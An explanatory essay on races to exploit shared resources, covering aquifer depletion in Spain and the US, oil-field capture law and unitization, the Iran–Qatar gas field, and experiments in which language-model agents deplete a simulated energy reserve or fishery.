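In *Groundwater and Ecosystems Damages*, Esteban and Albiac extend the Gisser-Sánchez model to include harm to rivers and wetlands. They apply it to two neighbouring aquifers in La Mancha, where depletion has dried up 80 kilometres of the upper Guadiana river. They count each cubic metre of depletion as 5 euro cents of damage, a figure they base on a survey of how much people value the wetlands and call a crude approximation.

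| Value over 30 years (€ million) | Western aquifer | Eastern aquifer |
|---|---|---|
| Free pumping | 430 | 810 |
| Farmers count the pumping costs they impose on one another | 1,500 | 1,150 |
| Farmers also count damage to ecosystems | 1,790 | 1,280 |

Most of the gain arises even if farmers don't count the ecosystems. In the western aquifer, free pumping uses up all the accessible water by year 12, and irrigation then stops. The simulation probably exaggerates the speed, because its pumping rises to 1 cubic kilometre a year. Farmers pumped an average of about 0.58 cubic kilometres a year during the 2000s, even though the authorities had largely failed to control them.

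In the east, about 1,000 farmers share the aquifer. They set up an association in 1995, after pumping costs rose and the water authority threatened to withhold their rights. Their yearly pumping fell from 0.42 cubic kilometres in 2000 to 0.30 in 2009. The west has around 70,000 farmers, who ignored the authority's quotas. A programme there paid €250 million to farmers who agreed to pump less, but depletion kept growing.

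### The High Plains aquifer

The High Plains aquifer, whose largest part is the Ogallala, lies under about 175,000 square miles of eight US states. Farmers began irrigating heavily from it around 1950. *Water-level and recoverable water in storage changes, High Plains Aquifer* (McGuire and Strauch, 2024) reports that by 2019 the water table had fallen by an average of 16.5 feet. The aquifer had lost 286 million acre-feet of recoverable water, about 9% of the original amount, and still held about 2.9 billion acre-feet. Between 2017 and 2019, the average level rose by 0.1 feet.

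At the average pace since 1950, the remaining water would last about 700 years, but this average is misleading because conditions differ so much from place to place. In one well, the water has risen 86 feet since 1950 (USGS 2024, the abstract of the same government survey). Farmers above a thin or heavily pumped part of the aquifer can run out while most of the aquifer is still nearly full.

Early estimates for the Texas part put the gain from the best plan at about 0.3%. According to Koundouri, a later study let farmers switch to crops that need less water as the water table fell, and found gains of 1% at a discount rate of 5% and 3.7% at a rate of 2%. Another study, of five counties in New Mexico, accounted for wells yielding less water as the aquifer drains and found a gain of about 3%. When demand was instead assumed to grow by 2% a year, free pumping and the best plan differed by about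 17%.

The race to pump the Ogallala may therefore have caused only a modest loss, even though the aquifer is heavily depleted. A sole owner would have pumped out much of the same water, because using it on the farms above has been very profitable. But most of these estimates treat millions of acres as one pool with a single water level, so they are of little use for areas where wells interfere with one another or run dry.

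### A market for groundwater in the Mojave Desert

The estimates so far come from simulations. *Do Environmental Markets Improve on Open Access?* (Ayres, Meng and Plantinga, 2021) instead uses land values to measure what happened after users of part of an aquifer in California's Mojave Desert got secure rights to its water. The Mojave is the driest desert in North America, but farmers there grow crops that need a lot of water, such as alfalfa. Their pumping lowered the water table by 30 feet between 1964 and 1990.

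A 1990 lawsuit led to a 1996 court settlement that gave each user a permanent right to a share of the permitted pumping, based on average use from 1986 to 1990. The permitted total shrinks over time, and users can sell or lease their rights to other farmers or to towns in the same part of the basin. The system resembles a catch share, except that a farmer who stops irrigating can sell the water to a town, where it may be worth much more.

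The rights cover only part of the aquifer. Their boundary follows the limits of the local water agency, which run along old survey lines, and the edge of the land that drains into the Mojave River. Neither has much to do with the water underground, so farms just inside the boundary should be similar to farms just outside it, apart from having rights. Ayres and colleagues compare land values on the two sides and find that farmland just inside is worth on average 220% more.

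This comparison leaves out the benefit of a higher water table, which farms on both sides share because water flows under the boundary. In the researchers' model, the difference in land values is therefore a minimum for the benefit at the boundary. The researchers found no jump there in other relevant features of the land. Data from 1976 to 1979 show a difference in land values about 37% as large as the later one, but it is not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that buyers may have expected a market because officials had already tried to create one.

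For the whole area, Ayres and colleagues estimate a benefit of $422–481 million in 2015 dollars, compared with $40 million to set up the market. The benefit to farmland is $350 million, or 40% of its value. They roughly calculate that at most 39% of the net benefit comes from trading. Much of this gain would be missing from the Gisser-Sánchez model, where demand never grows and no town offers to buy the farmers' water. The average benefit is much smaller than the jump at the boundary, so the 220% figure does not apply to the entire aquifer.

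### Groundwater levels around the world

A team co-led by Scott Jasechko collected measurements from 170,000 wells in 1,693 aquifer systems for *Rapid groundwater decline and some cases of recovery in aquifers globally* (2024). Scimex's *Groundwater may be rapidly declining in aquifers globally* reports that the water table was falling by 0.1 metres a year in 36% of the aquifers, and by more than 0.5 metres a year in 12%. It was rising by 0.1 metres a year in 6%. Most of Africa and much of Southeast Asia have few monitoring wells, so the figures may not hold for the whole world.

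The team had several decades of data for 542 aquifers. In about a third of them, depletion was worse in the 21st century than in the 1980s and 1990s, according to Fortune (2024). But Inside Climate News' *Groundwater Levels Around the World Are Dropping Quickly, Often at Accelerating Rates* reports that declines had slowed in 20%, reversed in 16%, and given way to rising levels in another 13%. Almost no rapid declines occurred where nobody farms the land. In part of the aquifer under Union County, Arkansas, the water is now 36 metres higher than in 2004, according to Scientific American's *Groundwater Is Declining Globally, but There Are Hopeful Exceptions*. Some aquifers recovered after users pumped less or switched to river water.

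California's Sustainable Groundwater Management Act of 2014 aims to stop overpumping across the state. It requires local agencies to plan for stable use and lets the state intervene where their plans fall short. Save US Farms' *East Turlock Farmers Are Cutting Groundwater Use Under SGMA* (2026) reports that the East Turlock agency beat its 2025 target but still has to achieve a 40% cut over 16 years. Elsewhere, the Kings County Farm Bureau is challenging in court the state's decision to put the Tulare Lake subbasin on probation. It argues that the state water board exceeded its authority, according to Solis's *Kings County judge considering whether to advance groundwater lawsuit* (2026). Lopez's *Kings County Farm Bureau lawsuit awaits court ruling* (2026) reports that a judge was still considering the case in October 2026.

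### What to measure

A falling water table does not show how much a race costs, since even the best plan for the Pecos basin lowers it by 111 feet in a century. Nor does the fact that an aquifer is a common pool. An estimate of the loss needs several other measurements:

- **The unpaid cost of one more unit.** For groundwater, this depends on the aquifer's size and storativity, the amount that everyone pumps, and the price of energy.
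- **The response to price.** If users would take almost as much after paying the full cost, free pumping wastes little.
- **The distance to exhaustion or lasting damage.** A limit that users will reach in 12 years matters far more than one they will reach in 700.
- **The speed at which the resource moves between users.** This determines how much of what one user saves a neighbour can take, and how soon.
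- **The number of users who can enter.** A fixed group can keep much of the surplus that newcomers would dissipate.
- **The value of later or different uses, and the discount rate.** Saving water is worth more if demand is growing, a nearby town will pay for it, or users care more about the future.

By these measures, the fuel tank shared by five AI agents is much more like an aquifer close to exhaustion than like the Pecos basin.

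## Oil fields: the rule of capture and unitization

Racing to pump an aquifer mostly changes how soon farmers use the water, but racing to pump an oil field also reduces the total amount of oil that owners can recover. Fast pumping wastes the underground pressure that pushes the oil out. Owners could avoid much of this loss through unitization, in which one operator runs the whole field and the owners split the proceeds. Unitization usually makes the owners richer as a group, but for decades most American owners did not agree to it.

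### From a fox hunt to oil law

The rule of capture comes from hunting. In *Pierson v. Post*, an 1805 New York case, Lodowick Post and his hounds were chasing a fox across empty land on Long Island when Jesse Pierson, who could see the chase, killed the fox and took it. Post sued and eventually lost. The state's supreme court held that a hunter owns a wild animal only after killing it, trapping it or wounding it so badly that it cannot escape, so chasing it is not enough. The majority wanted a clear test that would prevent quarrels. A dissenting judge objected that nobody would keep hounds if a stranger could take the fox at the last moment.

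Later in the century, American judges applied the same idea to oil and gas. They could not tell whose land a barrel had come from. In 1889, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania compared oil and gas to wild animals, since both can leave a property without the owner doing anything. Landowners therefore owned the oil beneath them only until it flowed into somebody else's well. When a landowner complained about a neighbour's gas well in 1907, the same court said the only remedy was to drill a well too.

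Most landowners leased their drilling rights to oil companies. *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1984) explains that these leases were often short and expired if the company did not produce oil quickly, which gave companies another reason to hurry.

### How racing traps oil underground

Oil sits in the pores of rock, usually with a layer of natural gas above it and water below. More gas is dissolved in the oil, like the gas in fizzy water. All of this is under pressure. When a well reaches the oil, the pressure around the well drops and oil moves towards it from every side, including from under neighbouring land. A company that drills more wells creates a larger zone of low pressure and draws in more of the field's oil.

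If the oil leaves slowly, the gas and water behind it expand and keep pushing it out. If it leaves quickly, the dissolved gas bubbles out and reaches the well first, because gas moves through rock more easily than oil. Each barrel then uses up more of the gas that would have pushed out the next one. The remaining oil thickens, and some of it gets trapped in pockets that would cost too much to drain. *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) reports that pressure in the Kelly-Snyder field in Texas fell by 46% between 1947 and 1952, and the gas that came up with each barrel rose from 870 to 1,163 cubic feet.

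Estimates of the lost oil vary widely. In the 1920s, a federal board put recovery at 20–25% of a field's oil under competition and 85–90% under controlled production. The second figure looks too high, since even well-run modern fields usually recover much less. In 1957, a trade journal estimated that fully unitized fields recovered 44% of their oil and partly unitized fields 39%, a difference of 5 million barrels in a field of 100 million. An unrestricted race would presumably lose more, especially in fields where dissolved gas provides most of the pressure that pushes the oil out. For those fields, another trade journal expected early unitization to multiply recovery by two to five.

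Each company bears only part of this damage. Suppose every extra barrel pumped today permanently traps half a barrel underground. A company that would have received 40% of the trapped oil loses 0.2 barrels, but one that would have received 1% loses 0.005 barrels. The small company also gains more from drainage, because most of the oil it can pump lies under other people's land.

Even if fast pumping did no damage, the risk of drainage would bring extraction forward. Nielsen (2016), in *A Supply-Side Story of Oil and Gas*, adds leakage to Hotelling's theory of how an owner spreads extraction over time. Suppose that a fraction l of each owner's remaining gas leaks to the others every year, that the interest rate is i, and that the price is proportional to R to the power −v, where R is total extraction and v lies between 0 and 1. The owners together then extract the remaining gas at a yearly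 rate of

(i + l)/v.

With an interest rate i of 5% and v = 0.5, owners extract 10% a year if nothing leaks and 20% if the leakage rate l is also 5%, so leakage has the same effect as a higher interest rate. Nielsen tested this on gas wells in Colorado and found that owners extracted faster when a rival drilled nearby, but not when the new well was far away.

### East Texas

The East Texas field, discovered in October 1930, had produced more oil by 1949 than any other American field. Its oil lay only 3,500 feet down, so a well cost about $26,000, and many people owned the land above it. Libecap and Wiggins count 147 companies with wells there by March 1931. Two years later, there were more than 1,000 companies and 10,000 wells. A one-acre lot in the town of Kilgore had 27 producing wells.

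By August 1931, the field was producing 738,035 barrels a day. The price of its oil fell from about a dollar a barrel in 1930 to around 10 cents at the worst point in 1931, although the Depression had also reduced demand. A low price is not waste in itself, because what the sellers lose the buyers gain. The waste lay in the unnecessary wells, the lost pressure and the use of oil for purposes that were barely worth 10 cents a barrel. Oil sold for about a dollar again by the end of 1933, so a secure owner who expected this would have left the oil in the ground. (The recovery was partly due to limits on output, which also raised prices for consumers, so a lone owner in 1931 could not have counted on it.)

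The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulated oil as well as railways, tried to stop the race in April 1931 through prorationing, in which a regulator limits a field's total output and divides the limit into quotas. Many companies ignored their quotas or challenged them in court. In August 1931, the governor declared martial law and used troops to close the field, and Libecap and Wiggins list a second closure in December 1932. Output still climbed to a peak of 1,074,180 barrels a day in May 1933. Controls began to work only when the federal government introduced its own under the National Industrial Recovery Act and restricted interstate shipments of "hot oil", or oil produced above quota.

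Small companies were the main opponents of the quotas. Of more than 50 companies that sued over the quotas or broke them between 1931 and 1933, only one was among the field's 24 largest. Seven firms that fought the quotas held a combined 94 acres but produced 50,000 barrels a day, about 50 times the field's average per acre. They were draining oil from under their neighbours' land, which the quotas would have stopped. The two largest companies, Humble and Gulf, refused to buy oil produced above quota and paid more to firms that stayed within their quotas.

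Libecap and Wiggins compare East Texas with four other fields in Texas and Oklahoma to see why it went so badly. They measure how many companies effectively shared each field by squaring every company's share of the wells, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. If one company has 70% of the wells and three others have 10% each, the total is 0.52 and the effective number of companies is 1.9.

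| Field | Effective number of companies | First private agreement | When companies kept to the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yates | 1.9 | within 2 months | under the private agreement |
| Oklahoma City | 5.0 | within 1 month | at first; later it needed state controls |
| Hendrick | 10.0 | none | under state controls |
| Seminole | 14.0 | none | under state controls |
| East Texas | 64.6 | none | under troops in 1931 and federal controls in 1933 |

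Drilling costs do not explain the pattern, since wells were cheapest at both Yates, the best case, and East Texas, the worst. Five fields are too few to establish an exact threshold, but Oklahoma City also shows the effect of new entrants within one field. One company held 67% of the land there at the start, and the first agreement limited the number of wells. Drilling then spread under the city, where the plots were tiny. By early 1932, 57 more companies had arrived, most with fewer than five wells, and private limits no longer held.

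The neighbouring Hendrick and Yates fields show how much money a race to extract oil can waste. At Hendrick, companies drilled one well for every 10 acres, at $57,000 each, when one for every 80 acres would have drained the field quickly. Seven out of eight wells were therefore unnecessary. The companies also spent $3.8 million in five months on tanks to hold oil they could have left in the ground. Yates had more oil but needed only $274,000 worth of tanks, because its owners limited production.

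### Why quotas per well led to needless drilling

A limit on total output protects a field's pressure, but companies may still compete for shares of the limit. In East Texas, the Railroad Commission gave each well the same quota. If a field may produce 100,000 barrels a day and has 1,000 wells, each well may produce 100 barrels a day. A company with ten wells gets 1,000 barrels. If it drills an eleventh, it gets 11/1,001 of the total, or about 1,099 barrels. At a profit of 50 cents a barrel, the extra 99 barrels a day bring in $18,000 a year, which pays for a $26,000 well in less than a year and a half. But the field produces no more oil, because the extra barrels come out of other companies' quotas.

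Drilling continues until the profit is gone, as happened with boats under the halibut catch limit. If a well costs the equivalent of $3,650 a year, about 5,000 wells would use up all $18 million of the yearly profit from the field in this example.

East Texas followed this pattern. The quota was 225 barrels a day per well in September 1931. For the next year and a half, companies drilled an average of 110 wells a week, and the commission kept lowering the quota to hold total output down. By December 1932, the quota was 37 barrels. Texas law guaranteed 40 barrels a day to wells that needed a pump, so companies installed $3,500 pumps on wells that flowed without them.

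A congressional committee reported in 1939 that the quota rules had contributed to 23,000 unnecessary wells in a single oil field, at an estimated cost of about $600 million. Engineers told the committee that 3,000 wells could have drained the field. The American Petroleum Institute had earlier put the cost of the unnecessary wells at more than $200 million, so the total is uncertain.

Allocating the production limit by acreage removes the reward for drilling extra wells. The owners at Yates first set quotas per well, then switched to acreage after too many wells appeared. When the state took over enforcement, it based half of each quota on wells and half on acreage. Companies immediately drilled 51 new wells for $750,000.

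Regulators nevertheless kept using quotas per well because small companies preferred them. A quota based on acreage limits a company with two acres to a two-acre share, whereas under a quota per well the company can increase its share by drilling more wells. Libecap and Wiggins therefore think regulators had to accept wasted wells to get small companies to agree to any limit. In East Texas, small companies kept resisting even after this concession.

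Prorationing still probably saved a lot of oil. Libecap and Wiggins report a comparison of 20 fields, each 15 years after its discovery. Ten that began under regulation were still producing 74% of their peak output, compared with 9% for ten older fields. The comparison exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because limiting output also lowers the peak. But prorationing was also expensive. The economist Morris Adelman estimated in 1964 that it was adding $4 billion a year to the cost of producing oil.

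### How unitization works

Unitization removes the reward for drilling as well as the reward for pumping fast, because an owner's income no longer depends on which well the oil comes from. Setting up a unit in a field that companies have already drilled takes five steps:

1. Engineers map the field. They use the existing wells to estimate the thickness of the oil-bearing rock, how porous it is, how easily oil flows through it and how much pressure remains.
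2. The owners agree on a formula that gives each lease a fixed share. The simplest uses acreage alone. Others also count the estimated oil under each lease, its wells or its past production.
3. The owners appoint one company as the unit operator and hand over their production rights to it.
4. The operator redesigns the field. It closes wells that waste gas, uses others to inject gas or water that drives oil towards the remaining wells, and ignores the boundaries between leases.
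5. The owners divide the revenue and the costs according to their shares.

The West Cement Medrano field in Oklahoma shows how much the fourth step can achieve. After the field became a unit in the 1940s, the operator plugged the wells that produced the most gas per barrel and put gas back into the reservoir instead of selling it. By 1951, it was producing 70,000 barrels a day more than it would have without the unit, according to Libecap and Wiggins.

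In the fifth step, each owner's share of the costs needs to match its share of the revenue. Suppose an owner receives 30% of the revenue but pays only 10% of the costs. A new well that costs $1 million and yields $500,000 worth of oil would lose the unit $500,000, but this owner would pay $100,000 and receive $150,000, so it would vote for the well. If it paid 30% of the costs, it would lose $150,000. Smith and Libecap (1999), in *The Self-Enforcing Provisions of Oil and Gas Unit Operating Agreements*, studied 60 agreements and found that matching cost and revenue shares align the owners' interests, but that fields with a layer of gas above the oil often don't have them. Owners of the gas may want to sell it early, while owners of the oil want it to stay underground and push the oil out. Smith and Libecap (2001), in *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool*, argue that voluntary unitization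 may be unable to prevent the losses in such fields.

When a unit covers only part of a field, some of the race to extract the oil continues. Owners of the Slaughter field in west Texas could not agree on one unit and ended up with 28 separate operating areas. They drilled 427 water injection wells along the boundaries to stop oil from crossing between areas. These wells cost about $156 million in total and would have been unnecessary with a single unit.

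### Why owners refuse an agreement that would enrich them

By 1947, owners had fully unitized only 12 of about 3,000 American oil fields. Libecap and Wiggins attribute this mainly to disagreement over what each lease was worth.

Suppose ten companies would earn $100 million between them by racing and $150 million as a unit. An equal split would give each $15 million, compared with an average of $10 million from racing. But if each company's engineers believe that its lease would earn $16 million in a race, the companies will together demand at least $160 million, and no division of $150 million will satisfy them all. The engineers may sincerely believe their estimates, because a well reveals only the rock close to it and they must guess what lies between wells. In talks over the Prentice field in west Texas, estimates of the rock's porosity differed by 60–100%, which helped delay an agreement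 for nine years.

A company may also be right about its lease but unable to prove it. Much of the evidence is in its own records, and its rivals know that any company would gain by exaggerating. They cannot pay more to those who ask for more, because every company would then ask for more. A laboratory study, *Imperfect Information, Multilateral Bargaining, and Unitization*, modelled bargaining on these talks and also found that imperfect information undermines agreement.

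The owners cannot correct the shares later. Once the operator has closed some wells and started injecting water through others, oil moves in new directions, and nobody can tell how much each lease would have produced on its own. In the agreements that Libecap and Wiggins examined, no unit revised its shares based on later production. Each company is therefore bargaining over its income for the rest of the field's life.

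Some owners hold out deliberately. If the others have already agreed, the last company can demand a larger share, and in the meantime it can keep draining oil from their land. A large company with leases all over a field is less likely to try this, because delay damages its other leases. A small company with one very good lease bears little of the damage. Texas also gave small leases generous quotas and permission to drill wells close together, advantages their owners would have lost under unitization.

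These disputes fade as a field ages, because further drilling shows how much oil each lease holds and there is less oil left to dispute. Private owners therefore tend to agree late, after most of the damage to the field has happened.

### Agreeing before anyone finds oil

Before drilling, nobody knows which lease is best. On federal land in Wyoming, companies typically formed a unit within about six months of identifying a promising rock formation and shared exploration costs in proportion to acreage. Once they found oil, the owners of leases in the proven area shared the revenue from that area, also in proportion to acreage, and other leases were added when wells found oil there too. An owner who thought the operator was neglecting a lease could drill there. If the well found enough oil, the unit had to include the lease and repay the owner several times the drilling cost.

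On federal land, the government received part of the oil revenue, so it had its own reason to prevent waste. It changed its leasing law in 1930 after competitive pumping at the Kettleman Hills field in California began to reduce its income. Under the new law, companies that unitized could keep their leases for as long as the unit lasted, and unitized land did not count towards the limit on how much one company could lease in a state.

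In Oklahoma and Texas, the law allowed units only after companies had developed a field. Oklahoma could force a minority to join, but Texas required unanimous consent. Libecap and Wiggins calculated how much of each state's oil came from units that covered an entire field:

| Year | Wyoming | Oklahoma | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 58% | 9% | 0% |
| 1960 | 64% | 24% | 7% |
| 1975 | 82% | 38% | 20% |

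They also adjusted for the average size of each state's fields and how depleted its reserves were. In 1975, the difference in policy still accounted for 59 percentage points of the gap between Wyoming and Texas, and 14 points of the gap between Oklahoma and Texas. With only three states, the calculation cannot rule out every other difference between them as a cause. For example, federal leases were large, so Wyoming had fewer small companies that might object.

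Timing is a more convincing explanation because results also differed within the federal system. On older federal fields that companies had drilled before forming a unit, negotiations dragged on or collapsed, as they did in Texas. Salt Creek, Wyoming's largest field, was discovered in 1917 but did not become a unit until 1939. Under the same government and incentives, only owners who negotiated before exploring formed units smoothly. Libecap and Wiggins describe these owners as bargaining behind a veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's term for choosing rules without knowing one's own position. The same reasoning would favour agreeing on shares of resources in space before anyone surveys them.

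### Laws that force owners to join

Where owners have already drilled, a government can break a deadlock by compelling holdouts to join a unit. Oklahoma passed such a law in 1945. It first required approval from the owners of 85% of a field, and the state lowered this to 63% in 1951. In a random sample of 261 units, 134 had less than unanimous support, so about half the sample might have failed or shrunk under the Texas rule.

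Small companies in Oklahoma tried to repeal the law in 1947 and then challenged it in court. Texas had more small companies, and for decades they blocked every attempt to pass a similar law. The companies that refuse to join units are thus the same ones that lobby against laws that would force them to, which makes a political solution hard to reach in the places that need it most. *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization* argues that this explains only part of the difference between the two states and also points to how they divided their land.

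Herrera writes in *Counterfactual analysis of compulsory unitization* that Texas remains the only state that cannot force companies into a unit. Herrera modelled companies competing for the same oil and found that compulsion would raise welfare more than making voluntary agreements easier, though neither would eliminate the whole loss. But under compulsion, a majority might choose a formula that takes value from the minority. Smith and Libecap (2001) argue in *The Economic Evolution of Petroleum Property Rights in the United States* that forcing owners into a unit may not improve welfare in some circumstances.

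More recent research has used the border between Texas and Oklahoma to estimate how the states' different rules affect production. Oil-bearing rock does not change at a state line, so wells just north and just south of it should be about equally good. *A regression discontinuity approach* (Balthrop and Schnier, 2016) finds that a well on the Oklahoma side produces on average 3,361 more barrels over its life, worth about $200,000 at $60 a barrel. An earlier dissertation, Balthrop's *Oil and Gas Production*, found that the Oklahoma wells produced more slowly at first but 150% more in total.

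This is stronger evidence than the comparison of whole states, but the figures are per well. If Texas companies drilled more wells on the same land, each well would produce less even if the field produced the same amount of oil. The result may therefore reflect both trapped oil and the cost of extra wells. Both are losses from racing, but only trapped oil reduces how much oil people can use. The states also differ in other rules that affect wells at the border.

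In his dissertation, Balthrop also compares neighbouring leases in the Slaughter field, which are under the same state law. When rival companies owned two neighbouring leases, rapid production on one reduced output from the other. When one company owned both, the harm was smaller or absent, as expected if the company took account of the damage to its own wells.

### A gas field shared by Iran and Qatar

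No government can compel two countries to form a unit. Countries often require unitization within their own borders but typically have no duty to unitize fields they share, according to Oil and Gas Journal's *Cross-border reserves development benefits from collaboration on rules, fiscal regimes*. When Britain and Norway drew their boundary in the North Sea, they agreed to try to reach agreement on any field that crossed it. Weems and Fallon's *Strategies for Development of Cross-Border Petroleum Reservoirs* notes that such clauses usually ask countries to cooperate but do not oblige them to develop a field jointly.

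Nielsen and three co-authors looked for signs of a race to drill in the locations of 29,285 offshore exploration wells. They found more wells than a random pattern would produce near national borders without a unitization agreement, but no significant excess near borders with one. Countries that get on well may be more likely to sign agreements and less likely to race anyway, so the agreements may not explain the whole difference. Rivalry over oil can also lead to war. Caselli and Morelli find that the presence of oil and its distance from the border help predict wars between states since 1945.

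Iran and Qatar share the world's largest gas field, which lies under the Persian Gulf. Iran calls its side South Pars, and Qatar calls its side the North Field or North Dome. The field holds an estimated 51 trillion cubic metres of usable gas, enough to supply the world for 13 years, according to Asian Oil and Gas' *Iran Brings South Pars Gas Platform Fire Under Control* (2026). The two countries develop their sides separately. Strategic Energy Map's *North Field / South Pars* (2026) describes an implicit race, since gas that Qatar extracts may reduce what Iran can recover. It attributes Iran's slower development to sanctions and a lack of technology and capital.

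The race has not been all-out. Qatar paused new projects on its side from 2005 to 2017 while it studied the reservoir. The field is also so large that neither country is close to emptying it. Iran's South Pars plants produced about 198 billion cubic metres in the year to March 2026, according to IranOilGas Network's *Iran’s SPGC gas output nears 198 bcm in last year*. The Bengali-language news site 24 Live Newspaper reported in December 2026 that Qatar plans to raise its capacity for liquefied natural gas from 77 to 142 million tonnes a year (roughly 200 billion cubic metres of gas). Even then, the two countries together would extract only about 1% of the field a year. Iran could suffer long before the gas runs out, because falling pressure makes gas more expensive to produce and some of it may move to Qatar's side.

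War has recently slowed gas production in both countries. Israel struck gas processing plants on the Iranian side on 18 March 2026, and Qatar's export centre at Ras Laffan was also damaged. Qatar's gas output fell sharply in the first half of the year (Grar, *Qatar : forte chute de la production de gaz en six mois*, 2026). By late September, Iran had restored about half of its damaged capacity (Offshore Engineer, *Iran Restores Half of Damaged South Pars Gas Field Capacity*, 2026). In November, it announced that it had restored another 20 million cubic metres a day, about 3% of the output on its side of the field (PressTV, *Iran restores 20m cubic meters of daily gas capacity at South Pars*, 2026).

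Qatar is also continuing its expansion, and the first new plant should start production in the first half of 2027 (Varghese, 2026, *First North Field East LNG train due in first half of '27*). A unit agreement would entitle Iran to a fixed share of the field's income even if it could drill only slowly. Qatar has little reason to offer such an agreement because it can already extract and sell the gas without one.

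## AI agents sharing a reserve in experiments

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents race for shared resources, as fishers and oil companies did, by giving groups of agents control of a simulated fishery, battery or budget. Most of these agents run on language models, the technology behind chatbots. In each round, an agent reads a description of the situation and replies with a decision. Many groups use up the resource, sometimes even when a selfish agent with a little patience would have taken less.

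### Four agents and one battery

In July 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published the experiment closest to the shared fuel tank. In each run, four copies of one model manage four electricity users who share an energy reserve. The models are GPT-5.4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite from Google and Grok-4.3 from xAI. Each user has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare during the day and needs 10 kWh at night. If each user stores its whole surplus in its own battery, each is 2.75 kWh short at night, and the four together are 11 kWh short.

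The reserve can hold 60 kWh and starts half full. It refills by the same logistic rule as the fish in Gordon's model, so it refills fastest when half full and not at all when empty. By day, each agent divides its surplus between its own battery and the reserve. At night, each agent can switch off some of its demand and requests whatever it still lacks from the reserve. If the requests add up to more than the reserve holds, every agent gets the same fraction of its request and the public grid supplies the rest. Heavy use also wears the reserve out and lowers its capacity.

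The researchers instruct each agent to keep its own service going until the run ends. They tell the agents that the reserve is finite and that heavy use can reduce later capacity for the whole group, but they do not ask them to protect the reserve or to cooperate. The agents cannot communicate or see what the others put in and take out, and they do not know that the run will end after 24 rounds.

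The main conditions differ only in how fast the reserve renews. The researchers describe each condition by a ratio, which is the users' 11 kWh shortfall divided by the most the reserve can renew in a round. Renewal can cover the whole shortfall at a ratio of 0.8, but only 9.17 kWh of it at 1.2. The table shows how far the reserve was below half full, as a percentage of the half-full level, averaged over all rounds and ten runs.

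| Demand ÷ peak renewal | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 1.2 | 39% | 46% | 58% |

All three models preserved the reserve when renewal could cover demand and overdrew it when renewal could not. At a ratio of 1.2, requests in the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times peak renewal, or about 11 kWh a round. This is almost exactly what the agents would have requested if they had stored their whole surplus privately and switched nothing off. The average ranged from 1.04 times peak renewal for GPT to 1.48 for Gemini, without subtracting what agents put into the reserve. The reserve still ended practically empty in 29 of the 30 runs. More than 93% of the energy that users had to take from the grid came in the second half of the run.

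To hold the reserve at half full, each agent would have had to give up only about 0.46 kWh a night, less than 5% of its demand (slightly more as the reserve wears out). Once the reserve was empty, each agent was short by up to 2.75 kWh every night.

### Selfishness or impatience

In the two-period example, self-interested agents drain the pool however well they reason, so depletion alone would not show that the agents chose badly for themselves. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore calculated what two kinds of ideal user would do with the same reserve. In the first calculation, a planner chooses a single policy for all four users to give the group the best service over time. In the second, each user chooses the policy that is best for itself, given what the others do.

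With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, the reserve stays at least half full in every condition in both calculations, so self-interest alone does not explain why the real agents drained it. The agents acted more like self-interested users who were also impatient. At a factor of 0.90, self-interested users drained the reserve about as far as Grok's agents did. GPT's results fall between the outcomes for 0.91 and 0.92, and Gemini's between those for 0.90 and 0.91. A benefit 20 rounds away counts for 36% of its face value at a factor of 0.95, but only 12% at 0.90.

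In Levhari and Mirman's fish war, by contrast, patience slows overuse but doesn't end it. The difference probably comes from how the energy experiment limits its users. A fishing country always gains from a larger catch, but an electricity user gains nothing from receiving more than its shortfall that night. The calculated users must also choose fixed fractions for contributing, switching off and requesting, and keep to them throughout, so none of them can take extra energy once and then return to restraint.

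The researchers point out that the comparison does not reveal a discount factor inside the models. An agent that misunderstood how the reserve renews, or that planned badly, would produce the same pattern. The end of the run was also hidden from the agents, and one that saw a 10% chance of each round being the last would be right to discount at 0.90. The search for a self-interested equilibrium was approximate, so a better selfish policy might exist.

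The researchers repeated the hardest main condition with the models set to reason for longer. Gemini's average shortfall dropped from 46% to 10%, but GPT's and Grok's did not improve. Longer reasoning can evidently reduce the apparent impatience, but not reliably.

Researchers can measure patience more directly by offering a model a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. A model that consistently prefers $100 today to $110 next year has a yearly discount factor below 0.91. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes this method and cautions that formulas for human impatience may not fit AI agents. People's bias towards the present is well established, but according to *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), researchers have not fully studied it in AI assistants. A model's answers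 may also differ from its behaviour when managing someone's battery.

### Simulated fisheries and self-made rules

Unlike the agents in the energy experiment, those in GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, can talk to one another. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a version in which agents play fishers who choose their catches at the same time and then discuss them freely, for up to 12 months or until the stock collapses. Most groups in the original study failed to preserve the fish, though larger commercial models did better. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) attributes most of the failures to agents that could not reason about the long-term consequences of their catches.

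*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to GovSim. Candidates with personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive propose a policy, the other agents vote, and each agent still decides its own catch. Groups with elected leaders survived 129% longer and achieved 55% more total welfare than leaderless groups. In one setting with eight GPT-4o agents, groups with elected leaders lasted an average of 4.5 rounds out of six, compared with 1.9 for leaderless groups. Groups with an unelected leader whom the researchers had made cooperative lasted 5.8 rounds, but those with an unelected competitive leader lasted only 1.1. Voting may help mainly by keeping bad leaders out.

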